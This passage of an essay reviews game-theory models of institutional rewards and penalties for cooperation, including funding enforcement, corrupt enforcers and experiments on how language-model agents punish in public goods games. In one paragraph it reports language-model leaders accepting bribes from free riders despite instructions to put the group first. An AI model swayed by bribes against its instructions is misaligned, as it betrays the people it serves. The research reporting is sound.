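2. Copying eventually makes the whole population the same. It then stays that way until a player switches at random. A lone cooperator has N − 1 steps to climb before everyone cooperates, and a lone defector has the same number in the other direction. Multiplying the ratio over these steps shows that a lone cooperator is e^(β(N − 1)(θ − g)) times as likely to take over as a lone defector.
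3. If random switches are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in one of the two uniform states, and the ratio in step 2 is also the ratio of time spent cooperating to time spent defecting. For a target share ω of the time, it must be at least ω/(1 − ω).

Taking logarithms gives

θ ≥ g + ln(ω/(1 − ω)) / ((N − 1)β).

A target of 95% here means that all players cooperate at the same time for 95% of the time and all defect for the rest, not that 5% of players are defecting at any given moment.

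Take 101 players, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, so that g is 1.02. The incentives needed for different levels of cooperation are:

| Selection intensity β | 5% cooperation | 50% cooperation | 95% cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 1.02 | 1.31 |
| 0.01 | −1.92 | 1.02 | 3.96 |

When β is 1, raising the incentive by 0.06 points takes the population from almost permanent defection to almost permanent cooperation, so a designer can treat the payoff gap as a threshold, much as with rational players. When β is 0.01, payoffs barely affect copying. The population cooperates about a quarter of the time with no incentive, but reaching 95% cooperation takes an incentive almost four times the payoff gap. Duong and Han say that the required incentive rises with β for targets above one half, but their formula shows it falling.

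Larger populations need smaller incentives because small advantages add up over more steps. With 1,001 players and β = 0.01, the incentive needed for 95% cooperation falls from 3.96 to 1.30. Knowing β is the hard part in practice. Duong and Han point out that it differs between populations and depends on the scale of the payoffs, although researchers can estimate it from behavioural experiments. An institution that doesn't know β would have to allow a wide margin or adjust the incentive based on how players respond.

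### Adding up the bill

In a single round, rewards cost more than penalties if most players cooperate, and less if most defect. Over many rounds, which is cheaper depends on how often most players cooperate.

Duong and Han add up the institution's spending over all the steps in which the population contains both cooperators and defectors, assuming that adding or removing a point costs the institution one point. They prove that rewarding is cheaper if the incentive θ is below the payoff gap, punishing is cheaper if θ is above it, and the two cost the same if they are equal. Cooperation for more than half the time requires a θ above the gap, so punishing is always the cheaper of the two methods for an institution with that aim.

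However, the saving can be tiny. In the example with 101 players, β = 1 and θ = 1.05, rewards cost only about 2% more than penalties under their formula, because it gives equal weight to two very different starting points. Punishing costs about 2.7 times as much as rewarding when the population starts with one cooperator among defectors, but rewarding costs about eight times as much as punishing when it starts with one defector among cooperators.

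A population that cooperates 95% of the time faces the second task far more often. *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2023) gives a formula that weights the two starting points by how often they occur in the long run. With this weighting, rewards cost about five times as much as penalties in the same example.

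Even this leaves out much of the cost of rewards, because the calculation includes no spending while everyone cooperates. That is reasonable for imitators, since they then have no defector to copy and the institution can stop paying until one appears. But rational players would defect as soon as the payments stopped, so the institution would have to pay about 106 points every round to keep all 101 players cooperating. If those players believed that defectors would be punished, the institution would have to pay only for monitoring.

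The smallest incentive that reaches a target level of cooperation isn't always the cheapest. Duong and Han give an example with three players, a benefit of 1.8, a cost of 1 and a selection strength (β) of 10. A reward of about 1.94 is enough for 70% cooperation and costs 26.4 points in total. By their formula, raising the reward to about 2.16 reduces the total to 25.6, because the population then needs support for less time. When selection is weaker, which in this example means a β below about 5.8, a larger incentive always costs more.

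Whether reward or punishment is cheaper may depend most on the assumed cost of imposing a penalty. An institution that holds deposits could impose a fine at almost no cost, whereas banning an agent might require a long investigation. Duong and colleagues show that, with N players, punishing alone is the cheapest policy in every situation if each point spent on it has at least N − 1 times the effect of a point spent on rewards, or 100 times the effect with 101 players.

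Penalties can also work less well than rewards if players can avoid them. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) simulates firms that choose between two technologies and do better if they choose different ones. Two firms can first sign a commitment to choose differently, with the firm that takes the more profitable technology compensating the other. An institution with a fixed budget per firm then either rewards firms that keep the commitment or punishes those that break it. Rewards produced more coordination at every budget tested. The institution can only punish firms that have signed, so penalties discourage firms from signing, while rewards encourage them to. The same could happen with AI agents if joining a monitored marketplace is optional.

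### Rewarding first, then punishing

An institution might hope to save money by rewarding cooperators only until they are common. Duong, Durbac and Han (2024), in *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation*, study institutions that pay only while the number of cooperators is at most t. The formula for the required reward becomes

θ ≥ ((N − 1)g + ln(ω/(1 − ω))/β) / t.

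With 101 players and β = 1, an institution that stops rewarding at 50 cooperators has to give each of them about 2.10 points instead of 1.05. One that rewards only a lone cooperator has to give it about 105 points.

These figures are also too optimistic. In the donation game, defectors earn more than cooperators who receive no payments, even if nearly everyone cooperates, so with a cut-off of 50, cooperation spreads below that point and shrinks above it. The formula describes which side eventually wins, but at β = 1 the population would stay split almost evenly between cooperators and defectors for longer than any institution could wait. Stopping the payments works better in a stag hunt, where players have no reason to defect once cooperation is common.

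Switching to penalties avoids this problem. In each round, the institution can either reward every cooperator or punish every defector, whichever costs less. If both methods are equally efficient, it should reward while fewer than half of the players cooperate and punish after that. If a point spent on punishing has twice the effect of a point spent on rewarding, it should switch when a third of them cooperate.

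Duong and colleagues (2023) prove that switching between reward and punishment never costs more than using either alone. In the example with 101 players, switching costs only about 27% as much as either method alone, if both starting points get equal weight. The saving grows with the number of players, N, because the total cost of either method alone rises roughly with N² ln N and the cost of switching with N². However, the institution must know how many players are cooperating in each round, which could be difficult if agents can hide their actions.

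Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015), in *First carrot, then stick*, reached a similar policy from different assumptions. In their model, an institution has a fixed budget for each group in a public goods game and divides it equally among the players it rewards or punishes. Each reward is therefore large when cooperators are rare, and each penalty is large when defectors are rare.

In one of their examples, groups of five players contribute 1 point each and the pot doubles, so defecting gains a player 0.6 points. The outcome depends on the budget per player:

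- Below 0.12, neither rewards nor penalties prevent everyone from defecting.
- Between 0.12 and 0.6, rewards alone lead to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. Penalties alone can protect full cooperation but can't establish it from a few cooperators.
- Above 0.6, either method leads to full cooperation.

If the institution rewards cooperators until half of the players cooperate and then switches to punishing defectors, a few cooperators can spread through the whole population with a budget of only about 0.31. Cooperation is hardest to spread when about half of the players cooperate, because the institution then has to divide the money among many players whether it rewards or punishes.

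Chen and colleagues prove that switching suddenly from rewards to penalties promotes cooperation more than any gradual shift. When the two methods are equally efficient, the switch should come when cooperation reaches 50%, regardless of the budget or how much the pot grows. In their simulations, after a single defector appeared, restoring full cooperation cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much with rewards as with penalties or the switching policy, and the gap was wider in larger populations.

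The policy also worked when players interacted only with their neighbours on a grid and the institution responded to conditions in each neighbourhood. Rewards first produced scattered clusters of cooperators, and penalties then helped these clusters grow and merge. Baumann and colleagues' planner also learned to reward first and punish later.

In the experiments that Chen and colleagues review, participants began by rewarding cooperators and switched to punishment when contributions were falling, whereas in the model, the best time to switch is when they are rising. Punishment also generally raised contributions more than rewards did, even when free riding was widespread. Chen and colleagues leave open whether participants were making a mistake or responding sensibly to something the model omits. For example, people may react to the threat of punishment before they experience it, which the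 imitators in the model can't do. Language-model agents may also be able to do this, so the order of rewards and punishment could matter less for them.

### Promises that cost nothing

An institution can sometimes get the benefit of a subsidy without paying it, as in the first section's example of the fast and slow services. Monderer and Tennenholtz call an outsider's promises of payment a *k-implementation* of an outcome if the promises leave each player with only one undominated strategy, the one the outsider wants, and the outsider pays at most k in total when the players follow those strategies.

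The smallest possible k is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to deviate, as in the first section. The proof constructs the promises. The outsider offers each player money only for playing its part. If all the others play theirs, the payment has to match what the player could gain by deviating. If they don't, the player may need a larger payment, but the outsider never has to make it because the others will play their parts.

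In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the outsider can promise each player 1 point for cooperating if the other cooperates, and 1.1 points if the other defects. A player then gets 3 points from either choice if the other cooperates, but 1.1 from cooperating and 1 from defecting if the other defects. Defecting is therefore dominated, so both players cooperate and the outsider pays the minimum of 2 points.

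The outsider can avoid paying only if the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, as mutual cooperation can be in a repeated game. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each player can choose only between the grim trigger and always defecting. One player's total payoffs are:

| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 10 | 4 |
| Always defect | 7 | 5 |

Both players using the grim trigger is an equilibrium, but so is both always defecting. A player who expects the other to always defect gains 1 point by always defecting too. The outsider can remove this reason to defect by promising 1.1 points to any player who cooperates in the first round and gets cheated. This raises the 4 in the table to 5.1, so the grim trigger is better whatever the other player does. Both players choose it, nobody gets cheated, and the outsider never has to award the points. The same promise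 works for any δ of at least 1/2, because a player who is cheated in the first round always gets exactly 1 point less than they would by defecting from the start.

Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games*, find a similar condition in a model where players share a resource that can run out. Each player's strategy sets its probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and after it defected. These probabilities evolve through small changes, while the resource grows or shrinks with the level of cooperation. The institution can reward a player who cooperates with a defector and punish a player who defects against a cooperator. To prevent total collapse from every possible starting strategy, the reward when the resource is depleted must be larger than the cost of cooperating, so a player who cooperates with a defector must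 end up better off than if both had defected. In this model, though, players do sometimes cooperate with defectors, so the institution has to pay the reward.

A free promise can still be a heavy burden on the outsider. Players must believe that the outsider would pay, which may require it to set money aside. It would also have to pay when players make mistakes. And if the promise applied in every round, two players could take turns cheating each other to collect the payment, together earning 4.1 points a round instead of the 4 they would earn by cooperating.

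The example also relies on there being only two strategies, which the outsider can tell apart from the first move. With more strategies, it often can't. For example, a player using the grim trigger and one that always cooperates behave identically until somebody defects. Monderer and Tennenholtz note that a system administrator who runs programs submitted by users could read the programs instead of inferring strategies from behavior. This would be much harder with language-model agents. Finding the cheapest promises can also be hard. The theorem gives the answer directly for a single outcome, but if several outcomes would be acceptable, choosing among them is NP-hard, so the computing time is likely to grow very quickly with the size of the game.

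### The cheapest incentive and the best one

These comparisons count what the institution spends, but not what players lose from penalties or gain from rewards. *The competitive advantage of institutional reward* (Dong, Sasaki and Zhang, 2019) compares the players' average payoffs instead. In its model, every player pays a fee in advance, and the institution spends the money on rewards, penalties or both.

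In their main example, groups of four players contribute 1 point each and the pot doubles. Full cooperation is worth 1 point per player before fees. With a fee of 0.25, their formulas give the following results:

- Rewards alone lead to about 46% cooperation and an average payoff of less than half a point.
- Penalties alone can maintain full cooperation, but the average payoff is 0.75, because the institution uses up the fees even when it has nobody to punish.
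- Spending two thirds of the fees on rewards and one third on penalties can maintain full cooperation with an average payoff of about 0.92.

Combining rewards and penalties works best at intermediate fees because the rewards return money to cooperators and the threat of penalties keeps them cooperating. At very low fees, no incentive works and penalties make things worse. At high fees, rewards alone can achieve full cooperation, and the players get all their money back.

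The ranking changes if players make mistakes. When they pick a strategy at random 10% of the time, rewards alone give the highest average payoff at every fee that Dong and colleagues tested. Mistakes keep creating new defectors, so the institution never stops punishing, which lowers the average payoff because nobody receives the points that punished players lose. The result also holds when the institution sometimes rewards or punishes the wrong player.

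This seems to conflict with the advice to punish once cooperation is common because the studies measure different things. Chen and colleagues try to minimize the spending needed to establish cooperation. Dong and colleagues assume the fees are spent whichever method the institution uses, so their comparison depends on whether the money reaches the players. An institution that has to raise its budget from outsiders has good reason to follow the first approach. A group of agents that funds its own enforcement should give more weight to the second, especially if its members make mistakes.

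The 2025 paper by Nguyen and colleagues brings the two together, because social welfare counts both the players' payoffs and the institution's spending. For every θ points that the institution spends on a cooperator, the cooperator receives aθ. In the donation game, each cooperator then adds b − c + (a − 1)θ to social welfare. What this implies depends on a:

- If a is 1, the payment cancels out. With strong enough selection, the incentive that maximises welfare is also at a low point in the institution's costs.
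- If a is below 1, some of the money gets lost on the way. The incentive that is best for welfare then differs slightly from the cheapest one.
- If a is above 1, each payment is worth more to the player than to the institution, as might be true of spare computing time. Welfare then keeps rising with the size of the payment, so maximising it conflicts directly with keeping costs low.

A wasteful subsidy can cancel all the benefits of cooperation. With 101 players again, and b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.5, a cooperator needs a subsidy of 1.02 points to match a defector's payoff, which costs the institution 2.04. Each cooperator then adds 1 + 1.02 − 2.04 = −0.02 points to social welfare, so universal defection would be slightly better.

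The exact optimum in this model is less reliable than the general point because Nguyen and colleagues, like Duong and Han, count welfare only while both cooperators and defectors are present. This leaves out the benefits of full cooperation once the population reaches it, so slowing the transition can even increase measured welfare.

Their simulations don't have this problem. In them, 10,000 agents sat on a square grid, and each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and copied the most successful one. Two cooperators got 1 point each, a defector facing a cooperator got 1.8, and everyone else got 0. The institution rewarded a cooperator only if few enough of its neighbours were cooperating.

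Among the rewards that brought cooperation above 90%, the cheapest overall was about 2.6 points per payment, and the best for social welfare was about 3.0. Unless otherwise stated, a was 1 in these simulations, so the extra spending doesn't count against welfare and even a small improvement in the players' results justifies it. The gap also depended on how the institution chose whom to pay. When it rewarded every cooperator on the grid and a was at most 1, the cheapest incentive was also the best for welfare.

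## Who will pay the cost of punishing and rewarding?

The calculations in the last section mostly assumed an institution that already had a budget. If the players have to provide the incentives themselves, enforcement becomes a second social dilemma. Everyone benefits when somebody punishes a defector, but each player would rather somebody else paid for it. A player who cooperates but doesn't help pay for punishing or rewarding is a *second-order free rider*.

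### The punisher's handicap

Suppose some players in the prisoner's dilemma are punishers, who cooperate and also pay 0.5 points to take 1.5 points from any defector they meet. Against a cooperator, a punisher earns the same as a plain cooperator. Against a defector, it earns 0.5 less. If y is the share of defectors, then on average

punisher's payoff = plain cooperator's payoff − 0.5y.

Nguyen and colleagues derive a general formula in which punishers earn less than plain cooperators by the cost of punishing times the share of defectors. At a cost of 0.5 points, the gap is 0.25 points a round when half the players defect and 0.005 when one in a hundred does. The two groups earn the same when nobody defects, but punishers never earn more.

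Punishers do deter defection if there are enough of them. A defector loses 1.5 points whenever it meets one, so defecting stops being worthwhile once punishers make up more than two thirds of the population. If this drives out all the defectors, punishers and plain cooperators behave identically and earn 2 points each. Imitators then have no reason to prefer either, and the two groups' shares drift at random. If the share of punishers falls below two thirds, the next defector earns more than anyone else and defection spreads again. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) describes this drift and adds that the risk of retaliation gives players another reason to leave punishing to others.

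Rewarders, by contrast, incur a cost whenever they meet a cooperator, so their payoff disadvantage is the cost of rewarding times the share of players who cooperate. This disadvantage is largest when everyone cooperates. Plain cooperators then collect rewards without giving any and gradually replace the rewarders.

### Punishing those who don't punish

One answer is to punish second-order free riders as well. But whoever punishes them also gives up some payoff, so the same problem returns one level up. Second-order free riders are also hard to identify. If everyone cooperates, there is nobody to punish, so a player who would refuse to punish looks the same as one who would punish.

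*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) studies a way around this, the prepaid enforcement described in the first section, under the name *pool punishment*. Anyone who hasn't paid into the punishment fund can be identified.

In the main example, the model draws groups of five players at random from a population of 100. Each player can contribute 1 point, which is tripled and split among the other four, so full cooperation earns each player a net 2 points. Players can also stay out and earn 1 point. A pool punisher contributes and also puts 0.7 points into a punishment fund, and each defector then loses 0.7 points for every pool punisher in the group. A peer punisher spends 0.7 points per defector to impose the same 0.7-point loss. Players copy those who earn more and occasionally try a strategy at random.

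If random changes are rare and players always copy the better earner, the formulas in the paper give the share of time that punishers dominate:

| Punishers available | Only defectors punished | Second-order free riders punished too |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | 14% | 100% |
| Peer only | 94% | 94% |
| Both | Peer 95%, pool 0.3% | Pool 100% |

Pool punishers do badly in the middle column because they always earn 0.7 points less than plain cooperators. Cooperators replace them, defectors replace the cooperators, and the cycle starts again once players stay out of the game. Peer punishers are replaced only through drift. A single plain cooperator among M peer punishers has a 1/M chance of eventually taking over, so peer punishment lasts longer in larger populations.

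Punishing second-order free riders makes no difference to peer punishers here. They can notice that someone failed to punish only if there is a defector in the group, and when random changes are rare, plain cooperators, peer punishers and defectors are almost never present together. The fund avoids this problem, but its members earn 1.3 points each instead of 2 because they keep contributing to it when there is nobody to punish. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) found that most human participants still chose the fund when it also punished second-order free riders.

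The fund is also more robust to erratic players. When players change strategy at random about 1% of the time, cooperation under peer punishment collapses and most players stay out of the game. A fund that punishes non-payers persists at much higher rates of random change.

It is less clear that a fund always has to punish non-payers, because two studies of populations in which players interact only with their neighbours disagree. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (2011) finds that the patterns neighbours form can keep the fund going without such penalties. *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) finds that the fund lasts only if the penalties are large enough to stop second-order free riders from prevailing. It would therefore be unwise to rely on local interaction alone to sustain a fund.

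The fund may also work as a signal, because money paid in advance shows potential defectors that punishment is coming (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014, *Sanctions as honest signals*). If players in their model can't respond to this signal, the fund needs both penalties for non-payers and the freedom to stay out. Software agents that can inspect a fund before acting might therefore need less coercion than agents that only imitate others.

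All of these punishers target only defectors. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) allows every possible strategy, including punishing cooperators. Coordinated punishment can still emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic players limit its stability. A fund's members decide what it enforces, so they could use it against cooperators.

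### Letting players leave

In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, if everyone has to take part, neither kind of punishment lasts and only free riders remain in the long run. A lone punisher among free riders pays for both the contribution and the punishment and gets nothing back, so nobody copies it.

The option to stay out lets punishers spread in a population of defectors. When everyone defects, players earn nothing, so they do better by leaving for the 1 point outside. Once most have left, a single punisher finds no partners and also earns 1 point. If a second appears by chance, the two can play together and earn more than those outside, and others begin to copy them. The outside option has to be worth more than universal defection, or nobody would leave, and less than the 1.3 points from cooperating with a fund, or nobody would come back.

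*The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* (Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues, 2012) combines the option to stay out with an outside institution. In its example, five players face the same tripled contributions, and each gives up 0.5 points to join or earns nothing by staying out. The institution sets the total penalty at I points per participant and divides it equally among the defectors.

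A lone defector in a full group therefore bears the entire penalty, 5I. Defecting saves it the 1-point contribution, so a penalty of I = 0.2 is enough to protect cooperation. If all five defect, each loses only I, and a player who switches to cooperating gains only if I is above 1. When participation is compulsory, a penalty between 0.2 and 1 protects existing cooperation but does not lead a population of defectors to start cooperating, as in Chen and colleagues' model.

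Voluntary participation keeps the population from getting stuck in defection. Defectors who meet only each other lose the cost of joining, so they leave. Small groups of cooperators can then form and attract imitators, while the penalty deters defectors from rejoining. With penalties, the population eventually reaches full cooperation from any starting point once I exceeds 0.2, compared with 1 when participation is compulsory. Before it settles, it may swing sharply between cooperation, defection and staying out. Voluntary participation makes little difference with rewards, and full cooperation still requires I to exceed 1.

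This appears to contradict the simulations of Ogbo and colleagues, in which penalties discouraged firms from signing commitments. But those firms could still do business with each other without signing, whereas a player in Sasaki and colleagues' model who avoids the institution can't play the game at all. An AI marketplace could impose the same condition if it controlled access to all trades, but countries share the atmosphere whether or not they join an institution.

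The entrance fee can also pay for the institution. Nobody can play without paying it, so second-order free riding is impossible. This assumes an authority that can exclude people and spends the fees as promised. Without one, voluntary participation may not be enough. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) reports that in very large populations, punishment funds rarely get started even when players can opt out of the game, because second-order free riders undermine them. In the paper's model, a matching fund that rewards cooperation can allow a punishment fund to emerge. The punishment fund then survives by punishing those who don't pay into it, while the reward fund disappears.

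### Subsidising the enforcers

An institution that can't watch every interaction could leave enforcement to the players and help those who do it. Nguyen and colleagues (2026) test this idea in a population of plain cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders, where an institution can give points to or take points from any of the four types.

In replicator equations for a very large population without defectors, even a tiny bonus for punishers breaks their tie with plain cooperators, so punishers spread instead of drifting. When there are defectors, punishers stay ahead of plain cooperators as long as the bonus exceeds what they lose by punishing. With a punishing cost of 0.6 points and a bonus of 0.15, they stay ahead while fewer than 25% of players defect. Without defectors, rewarders need a bonus larger than the full cost of rewarding to spread.

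The same equations show why all four types rarely coexist. In this example, punishers do as well as plain cooperators only when the share of defectors is 25%. For rewarders to do equally well at that share, their bonus must be exactly 75% of the cost of rewarding. With any other bonus, the three types cannot all do equally well at the same share of defectors, so no equilibrium includes all four types.

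In the numerical examples, a bonus of one twelfth of a point for punishers was enough to make a population of punishers stable. Universal defection also remained stable, so the result depended on the population's initial mix of strategies. Bonuses for rewarders alone generally didn't promote cooperation.

The simulations put 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 grid, each starting with a random strategy. Players met their four neighbours in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation paid 3 points, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 5 and a lone cooperator 0. They then tended to copy neighbours who had earned more. Punishing and rewarding cost the enforcer between 0 and 3 points, and changed the other player's payoff by between 0 and 3. The institution added or removed 1 point for each type it targeted:

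| Institution's policy | Cooperation compared with no institution |
|---|---|
| Reward plain cooperators | About the same, or a faster decline |
| Reward punishers | Higher |
| Reward punishers and rewarders | Highest among the reward policies |
| Penalise defectors | Highest among the penalty policies |
| Penalise rewarders | Lower |
| Penalise punishers | Close to zero |

Rewarding plain cooperators failed because they do nothing to deter defectors. The subsidy helped them compete against enforcers, and defectors then exploited them. Adding plain cooperators to a list of rewarded types also lowered cooperation when peer incentives were strong. Penalising punishers removed players who both cooperated and held back defectors. An institution might penalise punishers unintentionally, for example by banning private retaliation as vigilantism.

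The size of the subsidy probably matters too. A player on this grid gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator, so a 1-point subsidy can't offset that gain. In the replicator examples, where 1 point matched the gain from defecting, the same subsidy drew the population towards plain cooperation, although that state wasn't stable. The simulations don't show that a larger subsidy for plain cooperators would fail.

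The ranking also matters only when peer incentives are strong. Defectors survived in every case, and when an enforcer spent 0.6 points to change another player's payoff by 0.4 or 1, cooperation died out under every policy. When the same 0.6 points changed the payoff by 3, results differed between policies, but penalising defectors still preserved less than a third of the initial cooperation.

Peer punishment produced more cooperation than peer reward, but peer reward was better for social welfare. This is because each act costs the agent 0.6 points and changes the recipient's payoff by 3, so a reward adds 2.4 points to the total and a punishment removes 3.6. When rewarders were present, adding punishers raised cooperation but added almost nothing to welfare. Penalising only rewarders reduced welfare about twice as much as penalising only punishers.

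Nguyen and colleagues conclude that institutions should penalise defectors, leave enforcers alone, and reward rewarders if their budget allows. A designer who cares most about cooperation would put punishers first. Both recommendations require an institution that can tell the four types apart. The institution is also an outside body with no payoff of its own, so players cannot outcompete or bribe it.

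### Bribing the enforcers

Real enforcers have payoffs of their own. In *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption*, Lee, Iwasa and colleagues (2019) model them as umpires who copy the highest-earning umpires. In their example, two players each pay an umpire 0.2 points and then play a donation game in which cooperating costs 0.5 points and gives the other player 1. An honest umpire fines defectors 2 points. A corrupt umpire takes a bribe of 0.2 instead, so a defector ends up 0.3 points ahead of a cooperator. Because bribes add to an umpire's income, all the umpires become corrupt and cooperation collapses.

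Players can escape if they can find out what kind of umpire they have. For 0.1 points, a prudent player can check before the game and walk away. An optimistic player skips the check. This leads to a cycle:

1. When all umpires are honest, checking is a waste of money, so optimistic cooperators take over.
2. With nobody checking, honest and corrupt umpires earn the same. Corruption drifts in and then spreads as a few defectors start to offer bribes.
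3. Optimistic defectors and prudent cooperators replace the optimistic cooperators. With every umpire corrupt, the population settles at one quarter defectors and three quarters prudent cooperators.
4. A corrupt umpire now keeps only the pairs in which both players are optimistic defectors, about one in sixteen. It earns 0.8 points from each of those pairs, or 0.05 per pair on average. An honest umpire keeps every pair and earns 0.4, so honesty spreads and the cycle restarts.

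When everyone behaves well, vigilance has no visible benefit, so corruption appears, just as defection returned among the punishers. In a simulation with 50 players and 10 umpires, about 68% of umpires were honest on average over time. In larger populations with more random changes, corruption could settle at a steady level instead of fluctuating. Checks that take few resources limit the problem, but players must also be able to refuse a corrupt umpire, which agents assigned to a single compulsory platform couldn't do.

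Strengthening the central institution can undermine cooperation. *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (2013) adds bribery to a contest between pool and peer punishers. When the fund punishes non-payers only weakly, peer punishers persist. As the penalty grows, players do better by paying into the fund than by risking punishment, and pool punishers displace peer punishers. With extremely strong penalties, cooperation breaks down. This qualifies the case for a fund that punishes everyone who doesn't pay, because such a fund also removes the peer punishers who could enforce cooperation if it became corrupt.

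One response to these models is to pay enforcers. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) starts from corrupt societies, in which punishers defect without being punished. Small payments from cooperators to punishers can destabilise this arrangement and allow honest punishment to spread. The resulting societies are very stable and better off than the corrupt ones, even if some inequality of power persists. The payments work in the same direction as Nguyen and colleagues' bonus for enforcers, but here cooperators fund them.

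Another way to deter bribery is to audit the enforcers, as *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024) suggests for a tax-funded body that judges people's reputations. In that model, tax evaders can bribe the body for a good reputation either every round or only after it catches them. Like any other sanction, an audit deters only if the expected penalty outweighs the gain. If audits catch 10% of bribes and an enforcer loses 2 points when caught, the expected penalty is 0.2 points, so any larger bribe is still worth taking. Someone also has to pay the auditors and keep them honest.

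AI enforcers can also be swayed by bribes. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) gave language-model leaders the power to fine other agents. Leaders running on one model were more lenient towards free riders who offered them money, even when told to put the group's earnings first. Publishing the contributions, offers and fines had mixed effects, and sometimes left the group worse off.

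## Do language-model agents punish, and respond to punishment, as people do?

A self-interested player would let others pay to punish. People often pay anyway, and experiments since 2000 have found that this can keep a group cooperating. In similar games, some language models almost never punish and others punish constantly. Among the small models that researchers have tested most closely, the option to punish has tended to lower contributions or leave them unchanged.

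### The human benchmark

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known human experiments on punishment in 2000 and 2002. In the standard version, a public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round. Every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the contributor loses 0.6. Without punishment, contributions typically start at about half the endowment and then decline. When punishment is allowed, players see what everyone contributed and can pay to reduce someone's earnings, usually one token for every three removed.

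Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that people contributed an average of 3.0 tokens in the last round without punishment and 15.2 with it. Punishers in the 2002 experiment could not expect to profit from punishing, because no two players met more than once and a free rider who later contributed more would benefit only other players.

People also move to groups that can punish, though not immediately. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let participants choose each round between a group with punishments and rewards and a group with neither. Many initially preferred the group without sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 93% had joined the group with sanctions by the final rounds.

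People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free riders. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game with 16 groups of participants around the world in 2008, and found that players in some places often punished people who had contributed more than they did. One explanation for this *antisocial punishment* is that punished free riders take revenge on the cooperators they hold responsible. Where antisocial punishment was common, the option to punish increased cooperation much less.

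The human benchmark is therefore a range. Bin Tareaf (2026) notes in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* that most of the underlying experiments used university participants in Europe, North America and Israel.

### Early models mostly rewarded

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the 2006 experiment for language models in early 2025. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. In each round they chose a group with or without sanctions, and each group's pot grew by a factor of 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens. Each token spent either added one token to another member's earnings or removed three. The prompts did not include a goal for the agents.

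| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
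| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3-mini models are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other models, and their written reasons more often mentioned maximising their own payoff. Every model rewarded more than it punished, whereas people did the opposite.

Those ratios can obscure how much the agents punish. A reward moves one token from one agent to another, but a punishment costs the group four. If nobody had punished, the Llama agents' contributions would have earned them about 51.2 tokens each per round. They earned 46.8, which implies roughly one punishment token per agent per round. The GPT-4o agents contributed five tokens less but earned 48.1, more than the Llama agents, because they almost never punished. In the single run of o3-mini at high effort, the agents earned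 37.0 tokens, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

We also can't tell from the experiment whether sanctions raised contributions, because the agents could always join a group that used them. Llama might have contributed just as much without sanctions. Newer models have long since replaced all those in the table, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

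### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Other experiments test whether a model will punish a player who has treated a third party badly. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that o1 punished less than GPT-4o, both as the victim and as an observer. This fits the idea that reasoning models punish less because they calculate that punishing brings them no gain.

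By contrast, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Outraged AI* that all four models they tested (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) punished more often than people did. One player divided 30 points between itself and another player. An observer with 10 points could then pay to cut the divider's earnings to zero, at a price that varied by trial from 0 to 9 points. For o3-mini, the odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds.

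People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as punishing became more expensive. The models responded less to the cost of punishing, and GPT-3.5 punished more when it cost more. The models punished much more at a 16–14 split than at 15–15, but their punishment changed little as the split became more unequal. Asking a model to report its emotions first generally made it punish more.

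Language models are not always reluctant to punish, and how readily they do it probably depends a lot on the task. Liu and colleagues showed each agent one unfair act and asked it to punish or accept, which makes punishment an obvious response. An agent in a public goods game has to decide whom to punish and by how much, and it has other ways to influence the group.

People can also gain a reputation for trustworthiness by punishing. In a 2016 experiment, participants placed more trust in people who had punished unfairness, and these punishers did turn out to be more trustworthy. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) repeated this with language-model agents, which trusted punishers and non-punishers equally unless the prompt told them to consider their partner's past behaviour. The agents still punished 16% less in private than in public, as if their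 reputation were at stake, even though their partners might not trust them more for punishing.

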